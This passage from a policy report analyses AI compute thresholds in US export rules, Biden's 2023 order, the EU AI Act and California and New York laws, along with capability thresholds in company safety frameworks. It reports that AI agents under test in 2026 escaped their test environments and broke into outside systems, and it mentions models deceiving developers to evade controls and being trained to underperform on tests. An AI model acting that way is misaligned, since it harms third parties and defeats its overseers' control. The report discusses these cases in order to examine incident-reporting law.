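The limit applies to a total, so a chip maker cannot avoid it by making each chip a little slower. It also counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. An operator could still keep a site just below 12 million, or serve Chinese customers from several unlinked sites.

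The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers much as the 1996 computer rule did. After protests from industry and allied countries, the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

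Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds sites together.

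## How the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds entered AI law, 2023 to 2026

Export officials count the operations a chip can perform each second, but the AI laws written since 2023 set thresholds by the total number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and three American states later adopted the same figure. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators settled that December, uses 10^25. The training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known large model of the time, fell between the two thresholds.

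### The largest models of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, describes 10^26 as roughly five times GPT-4's total.

Few models came close to GPT-4 in training compute. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 the only model on the EU market with an official figure above 10^25 was Inflection-2, from an American start-up. They list GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 as above it by outside estimates. No developer had officially reported a model at 10^26.

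The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so a fivefold increase would take about 14 months. Anyone who chose 10^26 in the autumn of 2023 could expect developers to reach it soon.

### Why the US order used 10^26

The 10^26 figure had been in print for only a few months. Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces it to a July 2023 paper on regulating foundation models, which are general models that other developers can adapt. The paper suggested, as a simple approach, treating any foundation model above a certain amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and gave 10^26 as an example. Kutterer credits the Centre for the Governance of AI with the idea of regulating models by compute. Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of compute thresholds at that centre, so it isn't an independent assessment.

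Biden's order did not explain the figure, but others had argued for a threshold above every model already in use. Heim and Koessler argue that a model larger than any before it may have dangerous abilities that nobody can predict, so a government benefits most from hearing about it early. They accept that a threshold this high may miss risky models that already exist.

The order also covered plans, so it could affect companies before any model reached 10^26. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, and how they protected the model's weights (the parameters that training produces). They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26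 operations. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order's threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. One model had probably crossed it by July 2024. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this lower threshold made sense, because specialised biology tools take about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many organisations can afford to build them, and because data quality matters more to their abilities.

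In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip controls, proposed a rule to implement the reporting duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. A month later xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, two of the first models with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations.

### How the EU moved from 10^26 to 10^25

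The European Commission's original 2021 proposal mainly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, and placed few duties on the makers of underlying models. The success of ChatGPT led the European Parliament to ask for rules on foundation models in 2023. Training compute entered the negotiations late. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26.

On 28 November 2023, four weeks after Biden's order, the Spanish presidency of the Council sent member states a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it. Nine days later the compute figure was 10^25, according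 to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv. The number of business users became one of several criteria that officials could weigh.

The figure may have fallen because the draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A presumption at 10^26 would have covered none of the models that set this standard, whereas one at 10^25 covered GPT-4. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) later gave the same reason, that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. This explains why the threshold had to be below GPT-4's total, but not why it was set at 10^25, since 5 × 10^24 would also have covered GPT-4.

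The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought 10^25 was still too high. In a statement the day after the deal, he said it covered GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models (Hacker, 2023). Experts quoted by Fortune (2023) named only GPT-4. Fortune also mistook the threshold for a speed in operations per second, which would require about 32 billion Nvidia A100 chips.

The Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler put the cost at $7 million, but they counted only chip rental for the main run, at a price they called optimistic. At either cost, few universities or small firms could have paid for such a run in 2023.

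### What each law covers and requires

The EU Act and the American laws impose different duties on different groups of developers. The table leaves out the EU's lighter rules for all general-purpose models, which mainly concern documentation and copyright.

| Instrument | Status | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Notify the government of training plans; report security measures and red-team results |
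| EU AI Act | Model duties apply from August 2025 | 10^25, as a presumption | Commission can designate smaller models | Notify the Commission; evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect against theft |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning on a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down; undergo audits; report incidents within 72 hours |
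| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26, including later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days. Large: publish a safety framework; send risk assessments to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, applies from January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
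| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, applies from January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

The federal order's compute threshold remained influential after the order ended. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, the Washington research institute that had criticised the MTOPS limits, calls the threshold the reference point for most state bills.

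The state laws mainly require disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties, all of which involve publishing something or reporting to the state. The laws also limit the harms that developers must plan for. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. CSIS notes that New York's lawmakers dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, while California and Illinois included them in their laws.

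### Tests of cost and revenue

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have had to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 before the bill applied. If the price of an operation keeps halving about every two years, $100 million will buy twice as much compute each time. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective threshold without any amendment. This would have exempted smaller organisations that could newly afford 10^26 operations, but it would also have let developers train increasingly capable models outside the law.

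A revenue test depends on the company rather than its model, so under SB 53 two firms with identical models have different duties if one earned $600 million last year and the other earned nothing. This makes sense as a way to spare small firms the paperwork, but a start-up with billions from investors and no sales would also escape the heavier duties. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with $500 million in revenue. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

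New York also considered a test aimed at cheap models. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks lawmakers probably added this test after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025. They later removed it. CSIS points out that a law that names distillation would miss other ways of making small models powerful. Like the 1861 rules on engine wheels, the test would have tied the law to the methods of its day.

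### Which operations count

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the compute used in the main training run, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance concerned that run. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep recounting. But Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements made after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

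California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. Under Heim and Koessler's method, the same model would stay below the threshold. The difference matters more now that developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

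The rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Suppose Company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and Company B fine-tunes it with another 10^24. B's version is a frontier model under SB 53 because the total includes A's run. It is less clear whether B takes on a developer's duties. The Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model, which suggests that B is covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. But the same definition refers to the total that includes A's run, so B might be covered anyway. If B has less than $500 million in annual revenue, it would have at most the lighter duties.

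Under SB 1047, B would have become responsible for a new covered model only if its fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For A's model, a third is 4 × 10^25 operations, so B would be well below it. Both rules leave responsibility for most fine-tuned versions with A, the company best able to test the original model.

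The EU also deals with smaller copies of large models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that developers of distilled or quantised versions must take account of the compute used for the original if it was above 10^23. (A quantised model stores its parameters less precisely to run on cheaper hardware.) In California, the compute count for a new model trained from scratch on another model's answers would probably start from zero, because the new model does not modify the earlier one.

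Regulators still have no standard method for counting operations. Heim and Koessler think the details are not critical while totals grow fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 20 per cent equals less than two months of growth. But a developer just above a threshold has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lower number. In the EU, developers do the first count themselves, as the Commission confirmed after the December 2023 deal, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*.

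### A fixed definition and a rebuttable presumption

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law applies to the developer of such a model even if the developer can prove the model harmless, and it does not cover models below the threshold, however dangerous they are. CSIS reports that an abandoned draft would have required the Attorney General to propose how to handle risky smaller developers, though only the legislature could have brought them under the law.

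Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue in the same notification that the model does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

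If a badly designed training run uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations and produces a model weaker than its older rivals, the EU can release that model from the stricter duties, but California's SB 53 still covers it. If another company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to build a model that is unusually good at designing viruses, the EU can designate it for the stricter duties, but SB 53 does not apply. The EU can therefore exempt weak models above the threshold and include dangerous ones below it, but the Commission needs staff who can judge the evidence, and companies are less certain which duties apply to them. Kutterer suggests that negotiators allowed rebuttal because so little was known about the risks specific to such capable models. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has no such procedure, so a platform that disputes its designation has to go to court.

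### The case for compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds want an easy way to choose which models to examine. Training compute suits that purpose because developers know it in advance and outsiders can check it. Pistillo and colleagues add that cloud companies already bill customers for chip time, which an auditor can convert into a number of operations.

Tests of ability, the main alternative to compute thresholds, cost more and are harder to standardise. Evaluators use different methods and can get different results for the same model. They also find it much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot easily cheat on training compute, because using less of it for a given design also makes the model weaker.

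Larger models can also gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of. Pistillo and colleagues note that versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Even so, a regulator who waits for evidence of a dangerous ability may learn of it only after release, which is a good reason to require tests of every model larger than those already examined.

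The high cost of training runs above the thresholds helps limit the regulatory burden to a few organisations that can pay for compliance. The Digital Services Act similarly selects companies by size, requiring risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the number of users is a weak indicator of how harmful a particular platform is.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on it should be. They would let compute trigger reporting and testing, but not expensive safeguards. By that standard, the California and New York laws use compute modestly. SB 1047 went further, because it would have required developers to have a way to shut down a model even before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. The EU Act's duty to reduce risks might also go too far, but Heim and Koessler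 think the Act's codes of practice can adjust that duty to test results.

Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, as their supporters admit. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers reversed to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A compute threshold for general models cannot deal with such tools, so they need separate rules.

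Developers could also stay below a training threshold by moving work out of training. Some techniques improve a model's answers by using more compute each time someone asks a question, and Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer could use them to match a larger model's performance with less training. This would be similar to Nvidia reducing its chips' interconnect speed to fit the export rules.

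The case for a filter therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that this was likely, because the leading language models had consistently been those that used the most. It proposed setting a threshold between GPT-4 and its expected successor, and testing every model above it for biological and cyber risks. By June 2026, a new US executive order instead identified the models it covers by classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

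## How the compute thresholds have aged

No model had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden's order adopted that threshold in October 2023. The state laws that copied it still use it, but AI development has changed since. Developers spend more on training, so more models pass a fixed threshold each year. Better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given ability, and developers have more ways to make a model capable without adding much to the total that the law counts.

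### How many models pass the thresholds

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

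For its projection, Epoch AI first estimates the total operations in each year's largest training run, based on what it expects the leading developer to spend on its computing cluster, how many operations per second a dollar will buy, and how long the run will last. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below, and adjusts for how many developers it expects to keep up with the leader. Finally, it estimates how many notable models will appear that year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

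The three scenarios differ in spending, in the number of models and in how many come close to the leader.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 56 |

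In the median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so at that rate the largest run would take nearly 10^28 by early 2027, about 100 times the 10^26 threshold. The number of notable models grows by only 18 per cent a year in this scenario, but the total above the threshold doubles about once a year from 2027 to 2030 because ordinary models pass it too.

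The number of models above a compute threshold depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every modified version as a new model would cover many more.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of actual models, with data up to about the middle of 2025, which includes 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is marked as speculative. The median projection was ten such models by 2026, so developers would have had to release about eight more in the second half of 2025 to match it.

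The 33 models come from 12 developers, including the oil company Aramco. A year earlier, Heim and Koessler had found only four such models on the EU market. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI's list includes older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, that their count left out. Even so, the EU threshold now covers more than GPT-4 and a few rivals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which draws on the same Epoch AI database but uses its own forecasting model, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

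Even the count of past models is partly guesswork, because many developers disclose too little. When Epoch AI can't work out training compute from a model's size or hardware, it often infers it from test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't rule out. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25, while other estimates are above 10^26.

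Whether a rising count is a fault depends on the purpose of the threshold. If lawmakers want to pick out the leading models, most of the 235 models in the median scenario for 2030 would be covered by mistake. SB 53 leans toward this purpose, since it requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition each year so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But if lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer because a rival has used a hundred times more. American export officials faced the same choice when they raised the limits on fast computers.

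The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk. It adds that a category with hundreds of members no longer identifies anything exceptional. The second point is sound, but the first assumes that models well behind the leaders are harmless, which is uncertain according to SB 53's own findings.

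### Less compute for the same ability

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every d months. A level that took C0 operations at the start then takes, after t months:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/d)

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the halving time for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have halved about 2.4 times in the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026. Performance that would have taken 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take about 1.9 × 10^25, slightly less than GPT-4 used. If the halving time is 8 months, there are 4.75 halvings, and the figure falls to about 3.7 × 10^24.

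| Time for efficiency to double (d) | Basis | Compute now for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Reason Foundation | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 14.3 months | Study of 231 language models, slow end of its range | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 8.4 months | The same study, central estimate | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | Round figure | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 7.6 months | *The Closing Window*, slow end (threefold a year) | 3.1 × 10^24 |
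| 4.5 months | Study of 231 language models, fast end | 2.9 × 10^23 |

The 16-month figure matches one that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for programs that classify images. The 8.4-month estimate is the better guide because it comes from language models, which the laws are mainly about, but its data end in 2023. *The Closing Window*, from 2026, gives the newest range, a fall of between threefold and sixtyfold a year, or a halving time (d) of between about 7.6 and 2 months.

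The fast end of that range can't have held for the whole period. A sixtyfold fall each year for 38 months would reduce 10^26 operations to about 2.3 × 10^20, which a single Nvidia A100 chip performs in nine days. Nobody has trained a comparable model on one chip in that time. About eight months seems a reasonable working value for d, and at that rate the ability that Biden's order was meant to catch now takes less than half the compute of the EU's lower threshold.

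The formula has limits. No model had used 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the ability that figure stands for was always a guess. The published rates are averages over general language tests, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. Small developers may also lag behind the average, since companies often keep their best methods secret.

A developer who spends 10^26 operations in December 2026 can train a model that would have taken about 5 × 10^26 operations in October 2023 if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, or 2.7 × 10^27 if it doubles every 8. The models that now cross the threshold are therefore much stronger than a model at the threshold would have been in 2023. This weakens the complaint that too many models now cross it, but it also means that many models of the strength lawmakers had in mind now fall below it.

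### A cost test makes the drift worse

The amount of compute needed for a model to be covered by SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have risen as computing got cheaper, because the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

If a run of 10^26 operations cost $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029, its price would have fallen fivefold in five years, close to the rate Heim and Koessler report for computing. In 2024, $100 million would buy about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test would have no effect and the threshold would be 10^26. In 2029 the same money would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so a model could use three times the stated figure and still fall outside the law. If the price fell steadily, the cost test would begin to have an effect a little over a year after the starting point. On Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million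 for the run, it had an effect from the beginning.

Better algorithms would have raised the effective threshold further. If d is 16 months, efficiency doubles 3.75 times in five years, a gain of about 13-fold. If d is 8.4 months, the gain is about 140-fold. Multiplying these gains by the 3.2 from cheaper computing, a developer in 2029 could have built, without being covered by the law, a model as capable as one that would have taken between about 4 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^28 operations to train in 2024.

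The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let officials correct this. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new board.

### Ability that the training total leaves out

Training a model from scratch is no longer the only way to get a capable one. Besides distillation and quantisation, the Center for Data Innovation lists pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling, which reuses a trained model's parameters to build a larger one that activates only part of itself for each input. All four methods build on the abilities of a model that has already been trained.

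Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then trains a small one on its answers with 10^24. The small model's own training run uses 1 per cent of the compute in California's threshold, though the model may have much of the large one's ability. The EU's guidelines add the large model's compute, which brings the small model's total to just over 2 × 10^26. This works when one company makes both models. A company that distils a rival's model through its public service may not know how much compute to add.

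Compute used after training is harder for a training threshold to account for. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate work before it answers, and usually does better the longer it works. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, while one that involves 100,000 tokens of working takes 4 × 10^16. A billion of the longer answers use 4 × 10^25 operations, about twice as many as GPT-4's entire training run, and none of these operations count towards any of the thresholds.

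The compute used to run AI systems has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Reasoning models also make training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI doesn't infer it from test scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because those scores depend partly on how much computation the models use while answering. It lists both as probably above 10^25 but gives no specific estimate. A regulator who suspected a developer of under-reporting would have the same difficulty.

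A company can make a noticeably stronger product from the same model by using more compute per answer. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #172*, supports a 2026 proposal that companies' safety frameworks should take compute at the time of use into account, and that testers should measure a model's abilities at several levels of compute. The same post argues that a company should publish a new safety report if it later releases a mode such as Google's Deep Think, which uses far more compute per answer. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so such a release doesn't change whether a model meets the definition.

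### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's models were among the most capable available that year, so a definition meant to cover frontier models may miss many of them.

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in early 2025, when it indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement posted by Willison (2025). Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 operations. If its successors had followed the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, they would have passed 10^26 before the end of 2025. Most of the 2026 models evidently fell short of that growth rate.

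McCandlish's statement doesn't establish why. Better algorithms, a shift in spending towards running models, or a preference for models that are cheap to run could each explain it. The statement does make the projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027 look high, since Anthropic is one of the few companies with the money to train many of them. The conservative scenario of about ten seems closer, though other developers may have trained larger models.

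SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, so the legal effect depends on whether McCandlish's totals include it. If they do, the law's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model did not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the AI Act may cover models that California's law does not.

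### Why SB 53 did not cover the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and other companies were testing escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the companies had no duty to report these break-ins. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed its own case voluntarily.

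Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's reason at a legislative hearing on 10 August. He told lawmakers that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was referring to how serious an incident must be, not to the threshold for training compute.

The California State Assembly set out that bar in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. An incident mostly has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the threshold for such a risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human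 oversight, but only if they could cause harm on that scale.

A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This clause comes closest to covering the events of 2026. A model that escapes a test environment has got around a control, but it may not have deceived anyone, and a break-in that exposes some data does not obviously make a catastrophe more likely.

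Constantin reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The company wanted the definition of an incident to include conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. SB 53 already requires large developers to periodically send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using unreleased models internally, but that requirement would not by itself alert the state to a particular break-in.

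The compute threshold separately limits reporting, because the duty covers only incidents involving a developer's frontier models. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer would not have to report an incident involving it even if people died. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed models below the threshold from an earlier version of the bill, along with the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

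Changing the compute threshold alone, for example to 10^25, would not have brought the 2026 break-ins under California's law, because they would still have fallen short of the required harm. Requiring less harm would have worked only for models above 10^26, and McCandlish's statement suggests that many leading models are not above that threshold. California would have had to change the definition of an incident, and possibly the compute threshold too.

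The bar for harm isn't tied to technical performance, so it didn't age as the compute threshold did. But its drafters wrote it when AI break-ins were mostly hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that such risks have become documented concerns in the year since the law passed. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In November, state advisers recommended wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

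*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, blames the veto of SB 1047. Wiener has a point about incidents, because SB 1047 didn't require death or injury before an event had to be reported. It would have required a report when an event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold plus the $100 million cost test, so it would have covered fewer models, and a Claude model trained below 10^26 would have been outside it too.

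## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold applies to what a model can do, however little compute the developer used. Most capability thresholds come from companies' own safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards each ability requires. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

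Lawmakers now rely on these documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to defining risk levels in terms of what a model can do.

### From a harmful ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, shows the steps. OpenAI begins with a threat model, a plausible way an AI model could lead to severe harm. Here, the model helps a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon but doesn't know how. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without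 the model, which OpenAI defines as what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

Evaluators then choose tests, and because no company can ask volunteers to build a weapon, they use substitutes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Evaluators studied how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Each substitute leaves something out. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still give poor advice to someone whose cell culture keeps dying.

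OpenAI has to decide which results count as reaching the threshold. Suppose novices complete 40 per cent of a set of laboratory tasks with the model and 25 per cent without it. OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether that difference is "meaningful".

The last step is to apply safeguards. OpenAI must have strong protections against misuse before it releases a High model, and must secure the model against theft while developing it. The next level up is Critical, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

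Test results can be unclear. Anthropic's equivalent threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and use such weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had this ability, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. This was a cautious reading of the rule, though it made the trigger depend on how much Anthropic could prove about the model as well as on what the model could do.

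### How the tests age

Regulators can count training operations as precisely today as in 2023, but the abilities of a model trained with a given number of operations have changed. With a capability threshold, the company's description of the harmful ability stays the same, but the tests for it go out of date.

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020, is the familiar example of a test that no longer separates the leading models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93 without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. A threshold of 85 per cent on this exam would have caught GPT-4 and the leading models that followed, but it would not have shown which of them were more dangerous.

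Evaluators can write harder tests, but that takes time, and models keep improving meanwhile. METR's evaluators reported in November that the abilities needed for AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Automated AI research is one of the three dangers that companies' frameworks most often cover.

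Anthropic described the same difficulty with biology when it revised its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported gave an ambiguous result, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

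A released model can also cross a threshold without further training. Suppose a company tests a model by itself in March and finds it below the threshold. In June, outsiders connect it to a search engine and laboratory software, or find prompts that improve its results. The model's parameters and training compute have not changed, but its users can now do more with it. Seven of the twelve frameworks therefore commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full ability, and nine specify when or how often to test. Retesting is less useful for a model whose parameters the company has published, because nobody can recall the copies.

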